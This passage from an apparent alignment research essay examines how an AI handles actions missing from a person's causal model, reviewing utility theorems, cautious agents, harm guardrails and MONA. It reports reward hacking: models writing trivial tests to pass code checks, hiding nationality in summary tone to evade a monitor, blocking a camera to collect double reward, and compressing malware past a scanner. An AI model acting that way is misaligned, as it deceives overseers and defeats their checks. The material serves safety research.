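That is harmless if the scores are right. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) questions whether wrong scores would lead to disaster. It points out that, on a common definition, an AI that valued drinking green tea slightly too much would already count as misaligned. Such an AI would not necessarily pursue anything catastrophic. A reply has to show that some errors that look small have large effects.

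Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a theorem of this kind about things left out of a utility function. Their model makes these assumptions:

- A state of the world consists of L attributes, and people's utility U is continuous and increases with each one.
- A state s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is continuous and also increases with each attribute. The attributes therefore compete for a limited resource.
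- Each attribute i has a lowest possible value bᵢ.
- The AI's utility function is continuous and increases with each of only J attributes, where J < L. The AI eventually pushes that function as high as it can go.

If the process settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the AI's utility function is at its lowest possible value there. Otherwise, the AI could lower a missing attribute a little and use the freed resource to raise one that is in the function, so the state would not be final.

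That need not be a disaster, because the minimum may be tolerable. The main theorem gives the condition for a disaster. Suppose that, for every u, the set of possible states with utility at least u is compact, which here means that it includes its boundary and does not stretch to infinity. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. If these sets are compact and a missing attribute can fall far enough, optimisation eventually brings people's utility down to or below any given level, however low. Conversely, if this happens for every incomplete utility function, the sets must be compact.

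To illustrate the condition, let m be an attribute the AI cares about and k one it does not, with U = m + k and the limit e^m + e^k ≤ 2. The world starts at m = k = 0, where U = 0. The AI lowers k to its minimum and raises m as far as the limit allows.

| Lowest possible k | Final m | Final U |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.49 | −0.51 |
| −10 | 0.69 | −9.31 |
| −100 | 0.69 | −99.31 |

The gain in m never exceeds 0.7, while the loss in k is unbounded. If the limit were m + k ≤ 0 instead, the AI could trade one attribute for the other one for one indefinitely, and U would stay at 0. The sets would then not be compact, and the theorem would not apply.

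In a value transfer, a missing attribute is an ignored variable that people care about, like the lasting injury that outcome evaluation overlooked. The AI in that example was indifferent to the injury, but under Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's assumption about C, it would have a reason to allow injuries, because preventing them uses staff time or money that could go towards recoveries. They also prove that if the AI keeps the missing attributes at their starting values and otherwise uses people's own utility function, any gain by its measure is a gain for people. The harm in their model therefore comes entirely from the attributes that the AI's utility function leaves out.

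The theorem assumes that everything people value competes for the same resource and that the AI optimises without limit, so it is less general than it sounds. It also doesn't specify which actions cause the harm, and in the injury example the harmful action was a mapped one. The theorem therefore shows why an AI would have a motive to cause harm, but not that the harm is more likely to come from unmapped actions.

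### When nothing is missing from the utility function

An AI that overvalues green tea weighs something wrongly but leaves nothing out. Cross and colleagues study this case and two others. They call a utility function catastrophic if optimising it reduces the value to people to its minimum, whatever method the AI uses, and they ask when such a function can pass a test of similarity to human values.

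In one version, the AI's utility function increases with every attribute people care about, but its trade-offs between them may differ from people's. The possible combinations of attributes form a bounded set. Optimisation leads to the frontier of this set, where no attribute can increase unless another decreases. Cross and colleagues prove that some utility function of this type reduces human value to η or less exactly when some point on the frontier is worth η or less to people.

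For example, let a and b be non-negative attributes with a² + b² ≤ 1, and suppose people value 2a + b. Their best point is worth 2.24. They lose less than 0.1% of that value if an AI overvalues b by a tenth, and 20% if it reverses the weights. The lowest point on the frontier is worth 1, and an AI would choose it under some utility function that increases with both attributes. The harm from weighting errors does vary widely, but the green-tea example is at the mild end, and the scepticism about it looks justified.

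The results are worse when the test only limits how often the AI disagrees with people. If there are a finite number N of possible states and people consider none of them perfect, a catastrophic function passes once the test allows disagreement on 1/N of the states. The railway junction has four states, so a limit of 25% lets one through. With 20 switches there are about a million states, and the limit would have to be below about one in a million to prevent this. If people consider m of the states perfect, and their values take at least three levels, the threshold rises to (m + 1)/N.

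When states are continuous, no tolerance is strict enough to rule out catastrophic value functions. Suppose developers sample states from some probability density and require the AI's values to be within α of people's, except with probability below β. For every α and β between 0 and 1, some catastrophic function meets this requirement. Roughly, it matches human values almost everywhere but has a narrow spike at the state people consider worst.

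These results prove that catastrophic functions exist, but Cross and colleagues warn that the results do not show how likely training is to produce one. They call the function with the spike "not particularly natural". Still, the continuous version suggests how unmapped actions could matter. Developers who test a transfer only with actions they can describe will sample only the states those actions lead to. If other actions lead to states outside that sample, the test puts no bound on how wrong the AI's values are in those states.

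### Which classes carry the risk

False nulls are the clearest danger. In the pump model they account for a disproportionate share of the worst results, and the memory errors show that they occur in real systems and can escape ordinary testing. A rule that forbids only low-scoring actions also permits them, because the map shows them as having no effect.

Outside actions are probably as dangerous, although there is less evidence for this. The completion argument limits partial and overlapping settings but not an AI that rewires the valve or builds a third pump, because that changes which results are possible. Dullien's chained server is a close parallel because one changed bit gives ordinary requests new effects.

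Partial settings are by far the largest class in a model with large clusters, and most are harmless individually. They become a risk when a transfer scores each action separately and the AI can combine small steps into something nobody would have allowed as a single action. Overlapping settings are similar. Merged causes are dangerous mainly when the AI can choose between ways of doing the same thing and has a reason to prefer the harmful one, as with a diet that lowers total cholesterol by lowering the wrong kind.

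Ignored variables that people care about are a separate source of risk, which applies to both mapped and unmapped interventions. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem shows how an AI could have a motive to sacrifice these variables.

It is therefore more accurate to say that the worst options tend to work through things the person's model leaves out than that they have no counterpart in it. Searching for actions without a counterpart is a poor way to find these options, because it would find only four of the nine worst cases that remained once nobody could set the recovery directly.

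## Choosing a rule for interventions the map does not cover

Most unmapped interventions are harmless, but an AI that represents its actions in finer detail than people do will encounter them constantly. Its developers therefore have to choose how it handles them. Four rules leave both causal models as they are. The AI can give every unmapped intervention the same default score, avoid all of them, score each by a plausible worst case, or leave the decision to a person.

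### Five actions while one pump runs

The original pump model shows how the rules differ. Suppose the staff have switched on only pump 1, so the patient recovers. Under the utility 10R − D, this outcome has a utility of 9. Setting pump 1 to "on" changes nothing because it is already running. Closing the valve stops the recovery and lowers the utility to −1.

The table compares five actions under these assumptions:

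- Under the default and the ban, the AI looks up mapped interventions with ω_τ, the map derived from the states, so closing the valve counts as "do nothing".
- For the cautious score, the AI has two plausible theories about the valve. In one, the valve stops the drug. In the other, it isn't connected to anything. Every action, mapped or not, gets the lower of the two values these theories predict.
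- For human approval, a nurse who can see that pump 2 is off accepts or rejects each action.

| Action | True value | Default of zero | Default of zero, utilities lowered by 10 | Ban | Cautious score | Nurse approves? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 9 | 9 | −1 | Allowed | 9 | Yes |
| (P1, P2)←(1, 0) | 9 | 9 | −1 | Allowed | 9 | Yes |
| P1←1 | 9 | 0 | 0 | Forbidden | 9 | Yes |
| C←1 | −1 | 9 | −1 | Allowed | −1 | Only if she doesn't know what the valve does |
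| (P1, C)←(1, 1) | −1 | 0 | 0 | Forbidden | −1 | Only if she doesn't know what the valve does |

With a default of zero, the AI has no reason to choose leaving the patient alone over closing the valve. If the utilities are 10 lower, it picks one of the two unmapped actions but has no reason to prefer the harmless one. The ban rules out a harmless action and permits a harmful one. The cautious score ranks all five correctly, but only because one of the two theories is true.

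### Why "no value" can't mean zero

Treating an action without a value as worth zero is a problem because a person's preferences don't determine where zero is. In Halpern and Piermont's theorem, expected utility determines the ranking of actions. Adding a constant b to the utility function U adds b to every action's expected utility, because the probabilities sum to 1. The ranking stays the same, so U and U + b describe the same preferences.

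Suppose recovery scores −1 and failure scores −10. A default score of zero then ranks every unmapped action above recovery. If the developers add 20 to both scores, making them 19 and 10, the same default ranks every unmapped action below failure. If they add 5 instead, unmapped actions fall between the two. In general, if they add a constant b to every mapped action's score, an unmapped action with a default of zero ranks above a mapped action with original score V exactly when V + b is negative. The developers can therefore put unmapped actions anywhere in the ranking by choosing b, and the person's preferences don't determine b.

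*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a related problem with a robot that was unsure which of several reward functions its designer had meant. The robot described each action by a list of numerical features and judged it by its lowest reward under any of those functions. Shifting the features so that one action had only zeros made the robot choose that action unless the alternative was better under every reward function it considered. The paper attributes this to rewards being relative and needing a reference point.

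One reply is to define the default relative to other values, such as the value of doing nothing or the value of the worst state, so that it moves with b. In the five-action example, using the value of doing nothing gives each unmapped action a score of 9, which makes starting pump 1 while closing the valve look as good as leaving the patient alone. Using the value of the worst state gives each unmapped action −2, so the AI avoids them whenever it has anything better to do, which amounts to a ban. A default between these two doesn't help much either, because no single number is right for both P1←1, which is worth 9, and (P1, C)←(1, 1), which is worth −1.

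Developers can also end up with a default that nobody chose. A trained reward function returns a number for any input, even one unlike anything in its training. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a robot that learned to recognise grass and dirt and then meets lava. Its classifier gives the lava a meaningless label, which produces an arbitrary reward, so the robot may drive into it.

### Forbidding everything unmapped

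A ban needs no arbitrary number. It also stops the AI from switching off the pumps one at a time to get around a rule against switching off both.

However, a ban has serious drawbacks. In the pump model, the patient recovers in 72 of the 144 cases that a ban rules out. In the election model, a ban forbids almost everything an AI could do to individual voters. An assistant would break the rule if it changed one vote by reminding a voter when the polls close.

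This drawback can be acceptable when the AI's job is narrow. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) call limiting an AI to low-risk actions a sensible precaution. An AI that manages a data centre, for example, can choose freely within a safe range of settings. They add that this works only in fairly well-understood environments, where people know which actions are risky and there are few ways to achieve any particular result. Elsewhere, an AI that is forbidden to delete a file might still be able to overwrite it.

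Banning interventions that have no counterpart in the person's model removes 16 of the pump model's 36 worst cases. The person's model correctly predicts another 15, so an AI guided by its predictions has a reason to avoid those too. The last five are misread interventions that close the valve, and the ban permits them because they have counterparts.

The developers can't fix this by forbidding the counterpart of C←1, which is "do nothing", because that is also the counterpart of actually doing nothing. If they forbid it, the AI would no longer be allowed to leave the patient alone. Inaction has to stay allowed because time passes whatever the AI decides, and a rule that forbids every option, including inaction, is impossible to obey. Inaction can still be unsafe, because if the staff have switched on neither pump, doing nothing leaves the patient without the drug.

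Lorenz and Tull's stricter map gives a better repair. It has no counterpart for any intervention that touches the valve, so banning interventions without a counterpart stops every misread one but leaves the AI only 15. This rule is workable for two pumps and a valve. But in a hospital, almost any physical action changes something the staff ignore, even if only the wear on a switch, so the AI could do almost nothing.

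Either version has to list what the AI may do. A list of forbidden interventions would miss outside actions, such as connecting a third pump, because they don't appear among the interventions in the AI's model.

### Caution about what people want

An AI can be unsure about an action because it doesn't know what the action will do, or because it doesn't know how much people would mind. Inverse reward design addresses the second kind of uncertainty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the reward function a designer writes as evidence about what the designer wants, and they interpret it in light of the situations the designer had in mind.

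They assume that designers usually choose reward functions that work well in the training environment. Let w̃ be the weights the designer wrote down, and w the weights that describe what the designer really wants. Let φ̃ be the average features of the paths a robot takes in training when it follows w̃. For example, φ̃ may record how much grass and dirt the robot crosses. The probability that a designer with true weights w writes w̃ is then proportional to

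exp(β · w·φ̃),

where a larger β means a more competent designer. Bayes' rule turns this into a probability for each possible w.

If the training map has no lava, the lava entry of φ̃ is zero, so the true weight on lava drops out of w·φ̃. The designer's choice then carries no information about that weight. The robot remains as unsure about it as it was at the start, even though the designer's own reward function puts no penalty on lava. The robot then plans for the worst case:

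choose the path ξ that maximises the minimum over plausible w of w·φ(ξ),

where φ(ξ) are the features of that path.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on small grid maps. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of the test map was lava. In the harder tests, the robot had no lava detector and received only 50 numbers for each square. The designer's reward was 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. A robot that optimized this reward as written often crossed the lava, while the cautious robot largely avoided it. Both did worse when a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

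For a value transfer, this kind of caution can reveal a problem that outcome evaluation misses. In the version of the pump model where closing the valve causes a lasting injury but doesn't stop the recovery, outcome evaluation with one pump running gives closing the valve a value of 9, the same as doing nothing. A cautious AI would recognize that nobody had tested the utility function on a case with an injury, so the weight v on the injury is unknown and the action's value is 9 + v. If v could plausibly be anything from −20 to 5, the cautious score is −11, and the AI leaves the valve alone.

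The method can also make the AI too cautious. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the cautious robot would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. If the AI's model has thousands of variables that never changed in training, nearly every action will affect one of them, and the possibility of a large penalty for each would keep the AI from acting at all.

The reference point affects how serious this is. One option is to compare each action with doing nothing under every plausible utility function and score the action by the smallest difference. Doing nothing then always scores 0, so the AI acts only if some action is better than doing nothing under all of them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried a similar reference point, the robot's starting position, but got better results by comparing paths with the average behaviour in training. They suspect this was because the test maps resembled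 the training map. There may well be no such resemblance for an action missing from the human's causal model.

This research is old, and its scope was narrow. The robot had to solve a full planning problem for each reward function it considered, and every reward was a weighted sum of features. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) still describes several ways to plan cautiously, including taking the worst case for each state or for a whole path, or comparing states with a reference point, which a developer would still have to choose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected the next step to be asking the designer about the uncertain cases, which would also help with the pot of gold.

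### Caution about how the world works

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed a cautious agent. It keeps a large set of world-models and gives each a probability based on its observations so far. At every step, it selects models from most to least probable until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β. It then follows the policy, or plan of action, with the highest worst-case expected reward across those models. With β = 0.95, for example, it ignores only the least probable models, whose combined probability is less than 5%.

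The agent also has a mentor, who may be a person. It asks the mentor to choose an action when the mentor seems likely to do much better than the cautious plan, or when every plan has a worst-case value of zero.

The main safety result is about events that have never happened. Let E be such an event, for instance closing the valve while a patient is on the line, and let μ be the true model of the world. The proof compares μ with a second model, μ_E, which is identical to μ until E happens and predicts zero reward forever afterwards.

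1. Until E happens, both models make the same predictions, so no observation can favour one over the other. The ratio of their probabilities stays at its initial value, c_E.
2. If β is close enough to 1, μ_E is therefore always among the models the agent considers.
3. In μ_E, causing E is worth zero, so its worst-case value is zero too.
4. The agent then prefers any plan with a positive worst case. If there is none, it asks the mentor.

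Cohen and Hutter conclude that the probability that the agent never causes E for the first time on its own initiative is at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c_E · w(μ)),

where w(μ) is the probability the agent gave the true model at the start. The result requires E to be simple enough for a program to recognise within certain limits of time and memory, but nobody has to write that program or know that E is a danger. This makes the theorem a good fit for unmapped actions, since the nurse doesn't need a word for the valve.

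Cohen and Hutter limit rewards to between 0 and 1 and assume that the agent's actual rewards are always above zero. Unlike the default score, zero is then the worst possible value by definition, so shifting the utilities can't make it attractive.

The agent may need to be extremely pessimistic. Suppose it initially gives the true model a probability of 0.01, and c_E is 0.001. To keep the risk below 1%, β must be at least 0.9999999. Cohen and Hutter reply that the mentor could first make all the decisions for a long time, so that the true model's probability rises before the agent takes over.

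They also prove that in the long run such an agent does at least as well as its mentor, and that the probability of its asking for help falls to zero, so it does not end up paralysed. It can also do better than its mentor. If a mentor chooses between two actions by tossing a coin, and one earns twice as much as the other, the agent ends up choosing the better one more than half the time.

Relying on precedent is also more practical than banning unmapped actions. Nurses start individual pumps every day, but a model that only counts pumps has no intervention for starting a particular one. A ban based on a nurse's model would therefore forbid P1←1, whereas an agent that has watched her work has a precedent for it. Few nurses will have closed the valve during treatment, so the agent would have little precedent for doing that. People's behaviour can therefore give the agent a longer and more sensible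 list of permitted actions than their models do.

These results are about an ideal agent, however. Cohen and Hutter give a usable algorithm only for very simple sets of models, and the performance results hold only in the limit, with no indication of how long the agent takes to get there.

### A bound on the probability of harm

Cohen later worked with Yoshua Bengio and others on a version that checks individual actions. Their paper, *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), proposes a separate check, or guardrail, that rejects an action if its estimated probability of harm is above a threshold. The true probability is unknown because nobody knows which theory of the world is right, so they look for a plausible theory that gives the action a high probability of harm and use that estimate as an upper bound.

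Suppose the AI assigns a probability of 0.9 to the theory that the valve isn't connected to anything and 0.1 to the theory that closing it stops the drug. Averaging over the two theories gives a 0.1 probability that closing the valve causes harm. Bengio and colleagues describe two methods that are more cautious than averaging.

The first rule multiplies each theory's probability by the probability of harm it predicts and picks the theory with the largest product. Here the products are 0.9 × 0 = 0 and 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, so the rule picks the second theory. It therefore estimates the probability of harm as 1 and rejects the action. This estimate is provably at least as high as the true probability eventually, if the true theory is among the candidates and the observations are independent samples from a fixed distribution. An AI's observations seldom meet the last condition because its actions affect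 what it observes.

The second method drops that condition. It ranks the theories from most to least probable. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it, then uses the highest probability of harm among those it keeps. With α = 0.2, it keeps only the first theory, because the second theory's probability of 0.1 is less than 0.2 × 1, and it allows the action. With α = 0.05, it keeps both theories and rejects the action.

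The guarantee for this method is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate is never below the true probability of harm, for any action at any time, as long as

α < δ · (initial probability of the true theory).

If the true theory had an initial probability of 0.1 and the developers want 95% confidence, α must be below 0.005. They don't know which theory is true, so they have to guess how low its initial probability might have been.

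Bengio and colleagues tested both methods on a simulated machine with ten levers. Each lever pays a random reward, and the machine explodes if a reward is too high, so earning more conflicts with safety. They ran 10,000 games of up to 25 turns at each setting. The second guardrail rejected nearly everything when α was close to 0, so there were few explosions and little reward. When α was close to 1, it seldom rejected anything, and the machine often exploded. At values in between, it did about as well as averaging over the theories. The first method was about as cautious as the second with a low α. The result is modest because the guarantee is useful only at settings where the agent does very little.

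The experiment also shows how small the threshold must be. Even with perfect knowledge of the probabilities, allowing actions with up to a 10% chance of harm was dangerous, because 25 actions in a row at that limit have a 93% chance of causing at least one explosion. If the risks are independent, an AI that makes 10,000 small unmapped changes, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of harm, has a 63% chance of causing harm at least once.

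Tampering with the monitor poses a further difficulty. Suppose one theory predicts harm to the patient, and another predicts only whether the monitor records harm. As long as the monitor works, the evidence supports both equally. Bengio and colleagues point out that a low α keeps both theories in the set, though they don't expect the first to prevail over the second. The guardrail can therefore stop the first attempt at tampering if the first theory counts it as harmful.

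They leave several problems open, including how to limit excessive caution, how to calculate the probabilities for realistic theories, and how to prevent the AI from finding errors in a learned estimate of risk. They also assume that some theory in the set is right about harm. If no theory includes the patient's lasting injury, closing the valve will look safe even under the most pessimistic one.

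### Approval in training

The fourth rule leaves the decision to a person. Taken literally, it requires someone to approve each unmapped action before the AI carries it out, which is practical for closing a valve but not for making thousands of small adjustments a minute. Farquhar and colleagues move the approval into training instead.

Their method applies to reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it, usually for the total reward it collects over a whole task. The system can then learn reward hacking, meaning that it earns a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want. Some hacks take several steps, each of which looks innocent. Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA) removes the incentive for such plans. At each step, the system learns to choose the action that maximises

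immediate reward + approval,

where the approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. Rewards that arrive later don't count towards earlier actions. The system can still learn long plans, but only by taking steps whose purpose the overseer can see. Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings.

In the first experiment, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were valid and correct, not on how much they covered. Ordinary training taught the model to write correct but very simple tests, followed by code that passed them without solving the problem. The model trained with MONA earned less reward in training but did better on separate, thorough tests.

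In the second, a language model summarised an invented loan application, then accepted or rejected it based only on the summary. The correct decision matched the applicant's nationality in every case and their cash flow in 70% of cases. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Models with ordinary training learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The monitor almost never caught them. The MONA models scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing an applicant's nationality didn't affect the models' decisions.

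The third setting, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid on which an agent is meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it sees a box go in. An agent that first blocks the camera with a box can push in two boxes and collect the reward twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives rates taken from the original team's published data. The agent with ordinary training cheated 91.5% of the time and behaved as intended 7.7% of the time. The MONA agent never cheated and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time.

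MONA is relevant to unmapped actions because the overseer doesn't have to recognise a bad step. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, a scanner checks an AI's outgoing code, and the AI discovers it can make money by sending out malicious software. If the scanner's verdict is part of the reward, ordinary training may teach the AI to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. An AI trained with MONA gains nothing from compressing the code because the overseer sees no use in it. This holds even if the overseer has never thought of compression as a way to evade the scanner.

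MONA would do less to protect the patient from the closed valve, because closing the valve is a single step and MONA does not prevent reward hacking within a single step. If the AI gets an immediate reward for saving the drug, it can still learn to close the valve. Farquhar and colleagues say that developers should combine MONA with other methods and keep each step small enough for people to judge. But dividing actions into smaller steps also produces more partial settings, such as changing one vote out of 33, which are hard to describe with a person's causal model.

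How the overseer decides what to approve also matters. Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of options. At the safe end, the overseer approves a step only if it would help with a plan they could complete themselves. A less restrictive overseer predicts how useful the step will be if the AI carries on. At the other extreme, the overseer waits to see how everything turns out and bases approval on that, which is ordinary reinforcement learning. In the loan setting, the researchers based approval on the decision a fixed copy of a model reached from the summary. The hidden signals came back because the AI learned to influence the copy.

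One objection to MONA is that it rules out excellent plans that nobody understands. Farquhar and colleagues accept this drawback. They mention move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players at first thought the move was a blunder, and MONA would probably never have found it. They prove that a perfectly optimised MONA agent does at least as well as an expert if the approval accurately reflects how well the expert would do from each new position. In early 2025 they thought the systems of the time did not need MONA, and they meant it for much more capable ones.

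The reported success in Camera Dropbox relied on ideal approval, calculated from a policy that already behaved well. Heath replaced it with approval from simple classifiers trained on examples. The best of these agents never cheated but behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. Most runs were single trials, and training lasted at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat. So MONA works when the approval is very good, but it is still unclear how well it works with approval people could realistically provide.

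### When to ask

When an action is outside a person's causal model, it is safer for the AI to ask her what to do than to ask her to approve its proposal. In Cohen and Hutter's setup, a mentor chooses the action herself. They note that a mentor who instead watches and steps in may fail to recognise a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if she would never have caused it on her own. For example, a nurse who knows nothing about the valve will never choose to close it, but she might well agree if the AI suggested it.

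This also makes the AI lose good options that the nurse wouldn't think of. The best compromise seems to be to apply a cautious score to every action, mapped or not, and to involve a person only when no option has an acceptable worst case. In the five-action example, the AI wouldn't need to ask, because doing nothing has a worst case of 9. If the staff had switched on neither pump, doing nothing would be worth 0 and starting pump 1 would be worth 9 under both theories of the valve, so the AI could start pump 1 without asking.

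Now suppose the staff have left both pumps running and the patient is having a dangerous reaction to the drug. The pumps' switches have jammed, and closing the valve is the only way to stop the flow. Doing nothing and closing the valve both have unacceptable worst cases, so the AI should ask. The nurse can't suggest closing a valve she has never heard of, and her permission would mean little if she didn't know what it does. Somebody has to add the valve to her model before she can give a useful answer.

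## Extending the map or the human's model

Adding the valve to the nurse's model would give closing it a proper counterpart. The alternative is to keep her variables unchanged and enlarge the intervention map to allow more than setting variables to constants. A larger map works best for partial settings, such as starting pump 1, but helps little with a valve that her model leaves out.

### Soft interventions

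The interventions discussed so far are hard, meaning they fix variables at constant values. A soft intervention replaces a variable's equation with a different one, so the variable's value can still vary. Increasing the weights of a neural network, for example, changes how its parts respond to one another without fixing any of them. *Causal Abstraction with Soft Interventions* (Massidda, Geiger and colleagues, 2022) extends Beckers and Halpern's definitions to such changes. It allows the new equation to use only the inputs of the old one, so a soft intervention cannot create a new causal connection.

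In the main example, the low-level model multiplies two integers, X1 and X2, and the high-level model records only whether each number is even. That is enough to predict whether the product is even, because a product is even exactly when at least one of its factors is. Suppose a soft intervention doubles the value X2 would otherwise have had. X2 still varies, but it is always even, so the high-level counterpart is a hard intervention that sets "X2 is even" to true.

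A hard intervention can also have a soft counterpart. In another of their examples, the low-level model adds two bits and stores the result as two binary digits, while the high-level model stores it as a single number, Y3. Fixing the last digit at 1 is a partial setting and has no hard counterpart, because the sum can still be 1 or 3. Its soft counterpart is

Y3 ← 2·Y1·Y2 + 1,

where Y1 and Y2 are the two bits. The sum becomes 3 if both bits are 1, and 1 otherwise.

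Massidda and colleagues prove that, under the stricter of their two definitions, the counterpart must have a particular form. For a high-level variable Y, it comes from the following recipe:

1. Take any values for the inputs of Y's equation.
2. Find low-level values that translate to them.
3. Use the AI's equations, as changed by the intervention, to compute the values of Y's cluster.
4. Translate the result back into a value of Y.

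The answer must not depend on which low-level values one picks in step 2. Starting pump 1 fails this condition in the nurse's model because the only input to her equation for D is the number of pumps the staff have switched on. One cannot tell from that number whether pump 2 is one of them.

The recipe works if her context instead records each switch separately, as E1 and E2, so that D = E1 + E2. The counterpart of P1←1 is then

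D ← 1 + E2.

This matches the AI's model in every context, and the new equation has no input that the old one lacked.

All 36 partial settings in the pump example get a soft counterpart in this way, and the nurse's model predicts 32 of them correctly, as it did when they were completed. But completion worked only once somebody knew the context. A soft counterpart is one rule for all contexts, so the AI could show it to the nurse before anyone has checked the pumps.

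The drawback is that her context must include more detail. Two switches are easy to record, but in the election model, a rule for every possible change to a single vote would require the political scientist's context to include how each of the 99 voters is leaning, which the group totals were meant to avoid.

Soft interventions also correct some false nulls. In the energy example, setting the mass to 2 counted as "do nothing". If the high-level context records velocity V and height H, the correct counterpart is the soft intervention K ← V² and P ← 19.62H. The restriction formula cannot distinguish this from "do nothing", because both leave every pair of energies possible, but only the soft intervention predicts the right energies. The recipe does not help with the valve, because it changes only high-level variables whose clusters the intervention touches. The valve is in no cluster, so C←1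 still counts as "do nothing".

### When the counterpart is not unique

Beckers and Halpern's formula gives each hard intervention at most one counterpart. Massidda and colleagues show that this can fail once the high-level model allows soft interventions. Suppose X1 and X2 are never both odd, and a soft intervention makes X3 their sum instead of their product. Two high-level rules fit equally well:

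- X3 is even exactly when X1 and X2 are both even or both odd.
- X3 is even exactly when X1 and X2 are both even.

These rules disagree only when both numbers are odd. No context produces that case, but an AI could produce it by also setting X1 to 3 and X2 to 5. The sum would be 8, so the first rule correctly predicts an even number, while the second predicts an odd one. So a choice between counterparts that made no difference by itself can cause a wrong prediction when the AI combines interventions.

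To make the counterpart unique, Massidda and colleagues require the two models' equations to agree for every setting of the variables, including settings that never arise. The nurse's model fails this test. When a pump is running and the valve is closed, the AI's equation for R gives no recovery and hers gives a recovery. This disagreement counts even though the valve never closes by itself. Every intervention that does not act on R therefore fails, including doing nothing. Massidda and colleagues state that their stricter definition coincides with Beckers and Halpern's τ-abstraction when all interventions are hard, but the nurse's model is a counterexample if the modeller leaves the valve off the list of allowed interventions.

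Allowing soft interventions also adds unmapped interventions. Recovery depends on two pumps and a valve, so there are 2^8 = 256 possible equations for it that use no new inputs. When the valve is open and only one pump runs, half of these equations give opposite results depending on which pump it is, as in "The patient recovers only if pump 1 runs." None of these 128 equations can have a counterpart in terms of D.

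### Interventionals

Geiger and colleagues go further with what they call interventionals, which take the old equations as input and return new ones. For example, an interventional could reverse a switch, so that pump 1 runs exactly when it otherwise would not. Reversing the switch twice restores the original model, whereas repeating a hard or soft intervention has the same effect as doing it once.

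Interventionals include every change to a model that keeps the same variables and possible values. They can add connections, so the AI can represent rewiring the valve to follow pump 2 (C←P2), which was previously an outside action. If the nurse's context records both switches, a modeller could give this the counterpart "the patient recovers exactly when the staff have switched on pump 1 and not pump 2". Interventionals still can't express connecting a third pump, because that adds a variable.

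Geiger and colleagues call the full set of interventionals "unruly" and give an example in which an edit makes two variables depend on each other so that no values satisfy both equations. They therefore define exact transformations only for sets of interventionals that behave like hard interventions in two respects. Interventions on different variables must give the same result in either order, and a later intervention on a variable must cancel any earlier one on it.

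Fixing individual digits of a number meets both conditions and is equivalent to making hard interventions in a model with one variable for each digit. But some natural actions do not meet both. "Start one more pump, if any is off" has an obvious counterpart, which raises D by 1 up to a maximum of 2, and the two routes agree in every context. But if both pumps are off, doing it twice starts two pumps, so the second action does not cancel the first.

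Geiger and colleagues use interventionals mainly for concepts that a neural network spreads over several overlapping sets of neurons. One of their examples stores two bits in two numbers after rotating the axes by 20 degrees. Setting either number disturbs both bits, but rotating the axes back gives one variable for each bit. Similarly, in the pixel grid, the counts for the upper half and the left half overlap, but a person could instead count the black pixels in each quarter, and the quarters don't overlap. Painting the whole upper half would then be an ordinary intervention on two of those counts.

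### Projected abstractions

Some high-level interventions are ambiguous because they cover low-level ones with different effects. For example, raising total cholesterol could mean raising LDL or HDL, which affect heart disease differently. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* proposes projected abstractions, which represent a high-level intervention as a probability distribution over the low-level interventions it could stand for.

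The paper's example has two insurance companies and three plans. Of the two cheap plans, one has a 90% chance of paying a claim and the other 10%. The expensive plan has a 90% chance. The high-level model records only whether a plan is cheap or expensive, so the effect of "buy a cheap plan" depends on which cheap plan the customer gets. The paper weights the two by how often each company sells them. The first company sells the good cheap plan four times as often as the bad one, so a claim succeeds with probability

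0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

The second company has the opposite pattern, which gives 0.26.

In the low-level model, the company affects the claim only through the choice of plan. In the high-level model it also has a direct effect, because it indicates which cheap plan the customer probably has. The high-level model therefore needs an additional arrow from company to claim. Xia and Bareinboim tested this in their paper with neural networks trained on coloured images of digits. A network without the additional arrow could not learn the right answer, while the error of a network with the arrow fell with more data.

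A projected abstraction is accurate only while the low-level choices follow the assumed distribution, and an AI that always picks the option that suits its goals will not follow it. The paper notes that many distributions are possible and uses the one in which each low-level option keeps its usual probability. For an AI, the relevant distribution describes how the AI itself will act, which depends on its goals and can't be estimated from past data about the staff.

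Projected abstractions also translate only interventions on whole clusters, so they give P1←1 no counterpart. The table compares the three extensions. "With detail" means the high-level context must record the facts that determine the result, such as the position of each switch.

| Class | Soft interventions | Interventionals | Projected abstractions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial and overlapping settings | With detail | With detail | No |
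| False nulls within a cluster, such as the mass | With detail | With detail | No |
| Closing an ignored valve | No | Only if the modeller picks the counterpart | No |
| Merged causes | No | No | Correct on average |
| Rewiring | No | With detail, if the modeller picks the counterpart | No |
| Adding a third pump | No | No | No |

### Adding the valve

The other approach changes the human's model. Suppose somebody shows the nurse the valve and explains what it does. Her model then has three variables, D, C and R, and R = 1 exactly when D is at least 1 and C = 0. The state map becomes τ(p1, p2, c, r) = (p1 + p2, c, r).

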